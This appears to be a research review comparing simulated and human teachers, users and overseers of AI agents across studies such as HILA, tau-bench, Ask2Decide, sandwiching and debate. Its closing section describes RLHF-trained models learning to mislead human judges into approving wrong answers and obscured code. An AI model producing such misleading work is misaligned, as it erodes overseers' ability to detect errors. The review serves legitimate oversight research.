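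A further test suggests that students often had little left to work out. Teo and colleagues made the student answer right after the message, without further reasoning. This raised the net gain in code debugging from 0.17 to 0.24 and made little difference on brain teasers (0.27 compared with 0.30). The student clearly benefited from further reasoning only in mathematics. The gain from messages like these mostly measures how well the student can use a solution, so it overstates how much people's vaguer hints toward the same answer would help.

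#### Transfer to new problems

Vaguer hints might still teach the student more. To test whether the models' messages taught anything general, Teo and colleagues used new problems that required the same skill as an old one but looked different. They had a model name the skill, group similar skills, write the new problems and check the solutions. They used 100 new problems in each subject. The student's prompt contained either the new problem alone, the new problem with the student's own earlier attempt at the old one and the verdict, or the new problem with the attempt in which the teacher had helped.

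The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having nothing else in the prompt.

| Subject | Own earlier attempt | Attempt with a teacher's help |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −1 | −2 |
| Code debugging | −3 | −4 |
| Brain teasers | +3 | +4 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, and results with the teacher's help never differed by more than a point from results with the student's own attempt. Teo and colleagues suggest that the messages were too specific to the original problem. That is plausible, but the student's own attempts didn't help either, so this student may be bad at learning from an example in its prompt. The test could also have missed an effect of a few points. It didn't include the human teachers' messages, so it can't show whether their hints would have transferred better.

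### What the teacher knows

People who know more than a simulator can be much better teachers. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built HILA, a system in which three copies of Llama 3 8B work on a problem together. (This is a different Yang from the one who modeled repeated self-revision.) In each round, a copy can adopt another's answer, write a new one or hand the problem to a human expert and use the expert's solution. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o stood in for the human expert.

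For a smaller test, the researchers recruited 20 PhD students from technical fields and economics. The students wrote a brief idea and a full solution for each problem in advance. The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AMC) and multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU).

| | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 88.3 | 46.7 | 87.3 |
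| PhD students alone | 95.0 | 97.5 | 88.0 |
| HILA, GPT-4o on call | 77.3 | 33.3 | 67.3 |
| HILA, PhD students on call | 78.7 | 61.7 | 75.3 |
| HILA, brief human ideas at the start, GPT-4o on call | 78.3 | 34.2 | 79.3 |
| HILA, full human solutions at the start, GPT-4o on call | 90.7 | 65.8 | 86.7 |

On AMC, using GPT-4o in place of the PhD students would have underestimated their value by 28 points. The obvious reason is that the students could solve these problems and GPT-4o mostly couldn't. Current models are far better at competition mathematics, so using one as the expert would probably close this gap.

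The MMLU result is harder to explain, because GPT-4o and the PhD students were almost equally accurate there, yet HILA scored 8 points higher when it could hand questions to the students instead of GPT-4o. The students' explanations may have been easier to use, or HILA may have handed over more questions.

The last two rows help separate the effect of what the teacher knows from the effect of how much the teacher reveals, because the same people wrote the brief ideas and the full solutions. In mathematics, the brief ideas added only about a point to HILA's scores with GPT-4o as the teacher, while full solutions added 13 points on GSM8K and 32 on AMC. A one-line idea for a competition problem leaves most of the work undone, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not be able to finish it. On MMLU, even the brief ideas added 12 points, perhaps because a short remark about a multiple-choice question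 is often enough to identify the right option.

HILA also failed to use much of the help it got. The human solutions to the AMC problems were 97.5% correct, but the system solved only 65.8% of the problems even with those solutions in its prompt from the start. A more accurate expert would have made little difference to the system's score.

#### Finding the mistake

The PhD students in this study wrote their solutions without seeing the models' attempts, so they weren't correcting the models' mistakes. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, by contrast, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) asked 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests, with two people commenting on each program. GPT-4 then tried to repair each program 25 times per comment. It succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own comments and 52.6% with people's. On competition-level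 problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%.

Only two of the 80 human comments contained more than a line of code, so people weren't simply writing the fix themselves. The main difference seems to be accuracy. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 comments to be clearly wrong, compared with seven of the human ones. If wrong comments never led to a repair and all the others were equally useful, people would have succeeded 1.52 times as often as GPT-4 (73/48). The actual ratio was 1.58. On these assumptions, differences in style explain little of the gap, although people sometimes said they were unsure and GPT-4 never did.

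GPT-4 matched human annotators in *MINT*, but the annotators spent only 96 seconds on each comment, while Olausson and colleagues' participants had up to about 12 minutes. If the difference in time explains the different results, a simulator that matches hurried annotators may still understate what a careful reviewer can do.

The size of people's advantage over GPT-4 in 2023 is a poor guide to the present, because models now find bugs that GPT-4 would have missed. Models could even be better than people now. If a simulated teacher is better at diagnosis than the available reviewers, the experiment will overstate how much those reviewers would help, just as experiments with GPT-4 understated human help because GPT-4 was worse at diagnosis.

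#### Complaints that a model doesn't raise

Newer models still miss some problems that users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend found that models fixed more of the problems real users had complained about when they saw the complaints. They also had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the revisions that Gemini 3 Flash made with and without the complaints. This judge saw the user's request and both revisions but not the complaint. In the 215 cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time.

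The researchers speculate that the complaints contain information that models lack. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they used another model to judge which revisions had fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (kappa of 0.24).

They also ran a more controlled experiment in which a model planted errors in good answers, such as a reversed condition in a program. The labels in this experiment agreed well with human labels (0.81). Even so, the judge preferred the corrected answer in only 55% of the cases where Gemini 3 Flash, a model of similar ability to the judge, had needed feedback to fix the error. In cases where a much smaller model had needed feedback, the judge preferred the corrected answer 81% of the time.

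However, a model wrote the "user" feedback in this experiment, with information about the error it had planted. The results therefore show the value of having that information, whether a person or a model has it. In a smaller test with different levels of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback, 89.7% when told only that there was a problem, 92.8% when told what the problem was, and 95.6% when the feedback explained the solution.

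If models do share blind spots, experiments with simulated teachers can understate how much human teachers would help, for two reasons. A simulated teacher won't point out flaws it can't detect, and a model that judges the final answers may fail to reward a real correction prompted by a person's complaint. The second problem remains even if the teacher is human.

#### When both have the same information

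People don't always make better use of what they know than models do. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave language models a game that people had played in an earlier study. A learner moves down a map of connected points and collects a reward at each one. It knows only some of the connections and takes the best path it can find. The teacher sees the full map, the rewards and the learner's path, and can reveal one connection to the learner.

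The best strategy is to work out from the learner's path which connections they probably don't know, then reveal the one that would help most. A simpler strategy is to reveal a connection between two points with high rewards, whether or not the learner already knows it. Most models scored close to an ideal teacher that follows the best strategy. People fell into two groups. One did about as well as the models, while the other did worse and seemed to use the simpler strategy.

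In this game, results from a simulated teacher would therefore overstate what an average person achieves as a teacher. The learner always plans perfectly with what it knows, so gaps in its knowledge are easier to infer than a real student's. For that reason, the models' advantage may not carry over to messier tasks.

People and models also responded differently to help with their teaching. In the earlier study, people made better choices when asked to mark three connections the learner might not know, and they kept making better choices after the exercise ended. Harootonian and colleagues found that models could do the exercise well but didn't reliably teach better afterwards, and some taught worse. Simulated teachers may therefore be a poor way to test checklists or training meant for human reviewers.

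### Testing a lower bound on human help

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Magentic-UI* that simulated people give a conservative estimate of what real people could add to a system of AI agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. A person supervises the agents and can edit their plan, answer their questions and take over the browser.

The researchers tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that often require web searches or working with files. GPT-4o ran the agents. One simulated user was o4-mini, a more capable model, and the other was GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving each task in its prompt. Both could comment on the agents' plan at the start and answer requests for help. If the agents produced no final answer, the simulated user gave one.

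| | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | |
| With the more capable user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With the user that had the plan | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time and offer any kind of input. The bound holds for a particular user only if she knows at least as much as the simulated user, responds at least as reliably, and doesn't use her extra freedom in ways that make the results worse.

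The knowledge condition is the hardest to meet. The plans came from people who had worked out how to solve the tasks, and often contained the answer, so someone with such a plan would hardly need the agents. The more capable user had no plan, but it was a strong reasoning model that read every proposal closely. It may also have helped no more than a better model would have in any role. When o4-mini ran the agents with no user, they solved 42.5% of GAIA's separate test set, although those tasks may differ in difficulty.

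Much of the gain may come from answers the user supplied rather than from feedback. The user with the plan supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 of the 162, and the total gain was 21.6 points, or 35 tasks. If all 29 answers were right, they would account for 18 of those points, leaving less than 4 for comments on the plan and help along the way. Feedback would account for the entire gain if they were all wrong. This user was instructed to guide the agents without revealing the answer, and it mostly complied, revealing it in about 6% of the tasks that the agents finished themselves. That figure excludes the tasks in which the user supplied the final answer.

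Mozannar and colleagues' study of 12 real users gives evidence on how reliably people respond. Participants supervised three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They caught mistakes the agents had missed, such as using Monday's prices for a weekend visit. The simulated users couldn't have interrupted to correct such a mistake, which supports the lower-bound claim.

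Some participants saw errors and let them pass. One accepted five recipes when there should have been six. Another noticed that the agents were looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust the result anyway. Some checked every screenshot, while others glanced at the results as they appeared. A simulated user that comments on every plan doesn't represent the less careful participants.

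The extra freedom can also do harm, as when a person objects to a plan that would have worked. The study of real users didn't measure how often this happened or compare accuracy with and without the users' help. People get 92% of GAIA tasks right on their own, so a user who took over most of the work could add far more than either simulated user did, but that would remove much of the reason for using agents. A user who only glances at the screen now and then could easily add less than 12 points.

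The results are therefore a reasonable lower bound for an attentive user who has a worked plan and can say anything, including the answer. For an ordinary user, they could be too high or too low. Testing a third simulated user, GPT-4o without the plan, would have shown how much of the gain comes from a second look at the agents' work. Reporting accuracy separately for tasks where the user gave the final answer would have shown how much came from feedback.

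## People and models compared as users who hold missing facts

Researchers also use models to simulate the people an AI agent works for, such as a customer returning a lamp or a dispatcher who needs a delivery schedule. Like a teacher, the simulated user has facts the agent lacks and decides how much to reveal and when. In the notation used earlier, the user holds z and the agent is the student. Studies comparing simulated users with real people are larger than those for simulated teachers, some with hundreds of participants.

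### Facts that only the operator knows

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans or assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and a set of records that are incomplete or out of date. The operator who made the request has a few notes about today, for example that vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. If the operator rejects the agent's plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

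A solver finds the best plan with and without each fact, which gives every fact a value. Let ℓ be the loss of a plan x, from 0 for the best plan to 1 for an infeasible one. The regret of not knowing fact h is

Δ_h = min_x max{ ℓ(x; h false), ℓ(x; h true) }

Regret is the loss that the safest plan can still incur when the agent doesn't know whether h is true. If the same plan is best either way, the regret is 0, however important the fact sounds. In a task about blending candy, the price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend unchanged, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The tasks include many such decoys. Before its first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of four models that Tang and colleagues tested as agents, learned 52% of the facts that mattered but also 41% of the decoys. If the operator volunteered every fact, the test wouldn't show this difficulty in telling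 useful facts from decoys.

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They weren't experts in scheduling, so they got the notes, a check of each plan against the true conditions, and optional hints about which note a question concerned. The default simulator was a model with the notes and the answering rules in its prompt. The table shows the share of infeasible plans.

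| | Default simulator | People |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | 48.5% | 32.9% |
| Final plan | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Improvement, in points | 42.4 | 25.3 |

The agent scored lower with the simulator than with people at the start of an episode and slightly higher at the end. It gained 42 points with the simulator's feedback and 25 with people's, so comparing only the gains would make the simulator's feedback seem more useful, even though the final plans were about equally good.

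The operators' replies to wrong plans probably explain the faster recovery. People left out the correcting fact in 43% of these replies, only rejecting the plan or giving a hint, while the default simulator left it out in 7%. These replies can't explain the difference in first plans, because the agent submits those before any rejection. People revealed slightly more notes per reply (1.36 compared with 1.24), which may have helped.

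The reversal is less certain than the difference in replies. The percentages represent 32 of 66 first plans with the simulator and 26 of 79 with people, but only four final plans with the simulator and six with people. Chance could easily explain the difference in final plans, and just possibly the one in first plans.

The set-up may also have encouraged people to hold facts back. Their instructions covered answering specific questions, but not correcting a wrong plan. The app blocked pasting, so they had to type their replies, and half of those had 15 characters or fewer. A dispatcher who really needed the van by 10:00 might say so sooner.

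In the earlier overseer formula, leaving out facts lowers r, the chance that the student repairs an error the overseer has noticed. If w is the share of replies without the correcting fact, then

r = (1 − w)·r_told + w·r_untold

Suppose the agent repairs 80% of its wrong plans when it learns the fact and 40% when it learns only that the plan is wrong. If the user withholds the fact as often as the simulator does (w = 0.07), the agent repairs 77% of its wrong plans overall (r). At the rate people withhold it (w = 0.43), r falls to 63%. Researchers who have measured the repair rates with and without the fact could therefore correct for withholding without building a new simulator, as long as people hold back facts about equally often on easy and hard repairs.

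### A calibrated operator

Tang and colleagues built a new simulator, CalOp. For each turn, a program randomly chooses the operator's behavior, using rates from the human sessions. These choices include whether to reject a plan with or without an explanation, how many facts to reveal and how long the reply should be. A language model then selects the relevant notes, and a second call to the same model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

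| | People | Default simulator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the correcting fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Notes revealed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Final plan optimal | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Average loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

On eleven measures of how operators reply, CalOp's average relative distance from people was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the default simulator. About a third of this improvement comes from the first row of the table. The comparison uses all 321 human replies, half of which came from the nine participants whose behavior set CalOp's rates, so it only partly tests CalOp on new people.

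CalOp gave wrong or invented answers only 1.1% of the time. It is less clear whether it brought the agent's results closer to those obtained with people. The agent's final plans with CalOp were closer in average loss but further away in the share that were optimal, and the uncertainty intervals for all three operators overlap. Tang and colleagues don't compare first plans under CalOp with those under people, although the default simulator differed most from people on first plans. In a separate run on 24 tasks, 16 first plans were infeasible with CalOp and 14 with the default simulator. Fewer first plans had been infeasible with people than with the default simulator, so calibration doesn't seem to have made first plans more like those produced with people.

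The benchmark's main conclusion holds whether a person or a model plays the user. When the agent got all the facts in the opening message, only one or two of those 24 first plans were infeasible. With people, the infeasible share fell from 32.9% to 6.3%. As in *AlpacaFarm*, the difference between conditions remained large when real people replaced simulated ones, but the exact figures changed.

### Customers who are too easy to help

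People also make an agent's work harder by being vague, terse or impatient. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, a set of 165 tasks in which an agent serves airline or retail customers. They also had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

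In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

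Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into an index of how closely each simulator resembled people. Four scores cover behavior, one covers how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator matched its rates with people, and one covers how the simulator rated the agent afterwards. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 69.5.

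The index combines how human a simulator seems with how well it reproduces an agent's successes and failures, and a simulator can do well on one but not the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, yet the agent's success rates with it were as close to the human ones as those of different groups of people were to each other. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, likewise found that ranking simulators by the first property gives a different order from ranking them by the second. The second matters more for research on oversight, because a simulated teacher's wordiness is not a problem if students learn as much from it as they would from a person.

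People also disagreed with the benchmark's verifier, which compares the final state of the database with the expected one. They rated as successful 71% of the conversations it had marked as failures, and rated as failed or only partly successful 33% of those it had passed. People were probably wrong in some of these cases, because a customer can't see the database, but later audits have found errors in the benchmark too. Either way, a simulated teacher that relies on a verifier like this one will object to some work that a user would have accepted.

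#### Errors that cancel out

An average success rate can look right even when the simulator is wrong about most types of task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. The researchers then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible success rate from 0% to 100%, and had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers.

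The agent's average success rate was 50% with the simulator, by design, and 45.2% with US participants. But at a given level of difficulty, the two rates typically differed by 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator.

The finding about the hardest tasks partly reflects how the researchers chose them. An agent that really succeeds on a task 31% of the time has a 16% chance of failing it five times in a row, and success at the 0% level could only turn out higher with people. Luck is a less likely explanation at the 60% level. The agent succeeded on about 68% of all the retail tasks with this simulator, so luck alone would predict a rate of about 60% or slightly more. Each level has only three tasks, though, so one unusual task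 could shift its result a lot.

The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. A simulator that matches the first group's average therefore overstates the agent's success with the second by about 11 points. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the lower rate comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

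Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with the simulator and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With the simulator, they attributed 49% of failures to the agent alone and 40% to the user. With people, they attributed 24% to the agent alone and 62% to the user. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments where a simulated teacher gives clear feedback and most remaining failures look like the student's fault, because with human teachers, more of the failures would probably come from incomplete or confusing feedback.

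### Learning a person's style

A method that learns from simulated users may fail to learn from people. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could learn a user's preferences from edits. GPT-4o summarized an article, and the user revised the summary for an audience such as children watching television. In one method, GPT-4o saw the user's last five edits before it wrote the next summary. In another, it kept a written list of the user's preferences, while a baseline version did not learn from the edits.

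When GPT-4o also played the user, both methods, one using past edits and the other a list of preferences, reduced editing after a single article. With 30 people, the method that used past edits brought no significant improvement between the first and last of ten summaries. The list of preferences did bring a significant improvement, but Gröner and Chiou distrust this result because the eight people in that group mostly just cut sentences, and slow loading may have driven away more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method benefited people.

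Only 13 people used the method based on past edits, so the human test could have missed a modest benefit. The contrast between simulated and human users is still plausible because the simulated user's edits were longer and more consistent. Its summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. In the simulation, GPT-4o was also both the writer and the editor, so it only had to learn GPT-4o's preferences.

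Fatigue also makes human feedback harder to interpret. A person who leaves a summary unchanged may be satisfied or just tired. The researchers excluded 16 participants for leaving the first summary unchanged, because they assumed it always needed changes. In real oversight, nobody can remove tired reviewers from the results afterwards.

### What calibration can correct

Telling a simulator to act more like a person doesn't work reliably. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, while people did so in 6%, and the error in the agent's success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29. When Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be less polite, the match improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian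 and Kenyan participants, but got worse for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English.

Training simulators on human conversations looks more promising. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator this way and tested several simulators on τ-bench with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent succeeded 82–84% of the time when three leading models played the customer. With the purpose-built simulators, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the 63.6% given for human customers. Zhou and colleagues measured the same figure with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the leading models' apparent error comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2, and the purpose-built simulators may be less accurate than they seem.

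Calibration can also match how often people do something without matching what causes them to do it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT model pushed back after 27.1% of each. It reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was wrong. When the chatbot endorsed a false belief, this simulated user objected 58% of the time, arguing against the view it was supposed to hold. Showing it examples of real replies brought its overall rate closer to people's, but it still objected about equally often after challenges and endorsements. Another GPT model and two Claude models reacted to challenges more as people did. Models did all the labeling, so the exact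 rates are uncertain.

A teacher with this habit would notice many errors and raise few false alarms, so it would overstate what people achieve even if it objected as often as people do. CalOp could have a related problem because it leaves out the correcting fact at random. If people leave it out mainly when they don't understand why a plan failed, they do so on the harder cases, where CalOp would give the agent too much help.

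The checks that researchers use to validate simulators can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026; not the Zhou who compared 31 simulators) planted ten defects in a simulator, such as a tendency to favor one agent. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected only five or six of the ten, and their combined scores rose when the simulator had instructions to approve broken work. The researchers' new measures detected all ten, but were designed in response to these gaps.

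Of these defects, approving broken work is the most relevant to oversight because it lowers the detection rate c. Simulated users may do this even when the defect hasn't been planted. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), an evaluation framework, reports that simulated users are more easily satisfied than real users. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports average scores of 3.4 for simulated users and 1.2 for real ones on a ten-point scale of how readily users agreed with and validated a chatbot.

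### Customers, dispatchers and experts

The users in these studies mostly know facts about their own situation, whereas an expert supervisor has to make judgments. A dispatcher can say in one line that a van must be back by 10:00, and she is very unlikely to be wrong. A reviewer who suspects that an experiment needs another control group has to work this out from the plan, may be mistaken, and may need a paragraph to explain why. The participants in Ask2Decide also had a check that flagged wrong plans, so their sessions provide little evidence of how often people miss errors. The customers in τ-bench were following a script and lost nothing if the agent ordered the wrong item.

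Expert supervision does include some facts like the dispatcher's. Someone reviewing a research plan may know that a dataset's license forbids the proposed use, or that the laboratory has only two processors free this week. The results on withheld facts probably apply best to this kind of knowledge. The 43% figure may not apply, because an expert whose job is to write detailed feedback would probably leave out less than a participant typing into a web app. But an experienced reviewer may also sense that a plan won't work and be unable to say why.

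Measuring such habits in experts would take fairly little of their time. CalOp's rates came from 161 replies by nine people. At half an hour each, 161 expert reviews would take about 80 hours, a small fraction of the expert time that Ye and Benton's fine-tuned proxies would need. The reviews would show how often experts explain their objections and how much they write. But measuring these habits wouldn't give the simulator the experts' ability to find the flaw in a plan, and if it found different flaws, it would still teach the student something different.

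## Supervisors who are weaker than the student or lack the answer

Someone who oversees a capable model may have to judge an answer in a field she doesn't know, with no solution to compare it with. Researchers study this case by having non-experts or weaker models act as overseers without access to the correct answers.

### People with a model they can't fully check

In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, participants answered 100 four-option questions with access to a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and another 100 without it. The questions came from either MMLU or QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The table gives accuracy in percent.

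| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

These figures are out of date, since GPT-4o alone later answered 87% of the MMLU questions in the HILA study correctly. They also come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person in each group, who had scored 84% on MMLU or 89% on QuALITY without help, because sandwiching requires non-experts. Access to the model raised people's confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy.

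*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the conversations and suggests that the MMLU result may have arisen because people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

By a rough calculation, this strategy could give an accuracy of about 76%, almost exactly what people with the model achieved, without anyone having to judge whether the model is right. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess the others. With four options, an accuracy of 57.2% means that k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k is 43%. If they answer those questions themselves and accept the model's direct answer to the other 57%, they get 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The calculation is somewhat generous, because it assumes that people know which answers they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't.

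The advantage over the model alone is k(1 − m), where m is the model's accuracy. With k at 43%, the advantage is 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57% of the time and 2 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

The transcripts fit this explanation but don't prove it. On MMLU, participants wrote an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for those they got wrong, and did best when they didn't consult the model. However, hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. There was no such pattern on QuALITY, where few participants could have known the answers because the questions were about a story they hadn't read. They asked the model for quotations and looked these up in the text, which let them check its claims.

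### Checking an answer or just accepting it

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments that compared human oversight with accepting every answer the model gave. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each had two possible answers, and the model was right on 75% of them. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

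In the smaller experiment, which the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes in full, 192 people each discussed four questions with a version of GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting the model's original answers. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both options did better than the others when the model's original answer was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

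Some of the errors that people seemed to catch were errors that the model didn't repeat. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Altogether, the freelancers spent roughly 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

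Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Some wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Finding nothing against an answer is some reason to trust it more, but a layperson may be unlikely to find an error even if there is one. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, legal, medical and language experts judged that only 39% of its research suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

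The earlier overseer formula shows why accepting every answer is hard to beat. On a two-option question, overturning a wrong answer makes it right. If the model is right 75% of the time, an overseer improves accuracy only if she overturns wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which she overturns right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19 to 1.

Recchia and colleagues therefore want tests of oversight to include a condition in which people see the answer the model would really give, and to show that the proposed method does better than deferring to that answer. They know of no published experiment with human judges and a frontier model in which a method has done better than deference. They tested only very simple methods with laypeople, so their null results are weak evidence about what experts or better methods could achieve.

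### Debates with human judges

Debate may be one of the better methods. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate and several variations with 507 people. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no answer key. Each defended one of two statements on a topic such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and the judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

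With debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, figures that match 38 and 53 out of 92 people. It started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. With so few judges, true accuracy after debate could still be close to chance. When a single copy of the model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3%, and letting judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

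This experiment doesn't include the comparison Recchia and colleagues ask for. The single adviser had to defend the false statement half the time, so a judge who always accepted its view would score only 50%. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 each chose the true statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate. A person who had just asked one of these models would probably have done much better than the people who read the debates.

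Carro and colleagues also used models as judges, but the model judges' results would have been a poor guide to those of the human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's from 72% to 48%. The researchers also instructed model judges to hold false beliefs, to imitate people who have them. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under these instructions fell from 13% to 8% after the debate.

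The instructions may explain much of this, because the model was told to hold the belief it kept. Here, a model kept its false belief despite a good argument, whereas in the experiment by Do and colleagues, models role-playing students gave up their misconceptions almost regardless of what the teacher wrote. In both cases, the role-played beliefs didn't respond to evidence as a person's might.

Debate may also help less as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given difference in strength between overseer and model, but success fell in all four games as the model grew stronger.

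### When training makes errors harder to catch

An overseer's detection rate can also fall because the student learns from her approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a student on scores from a model that imitates human ratings. They trained one small model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

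| | Change in human approval, points | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, grader trained on general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| QuALITY, grader trained for the task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the second row, the overseer formula's detection rate c fell from 59% to 35%. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human judges wrote.

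*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems in the original paper's training. The training code cut the QuALITY stories so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The grader didn't see the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. In the programming task, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may itself have encouraged dense code.

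They repeated the training in the first row's setting, but gave both the student and the grader the full story, used a newer student model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the student's stories short and hid them from the grader again, the student learned almost nothing, though its accuracy didn't fall.

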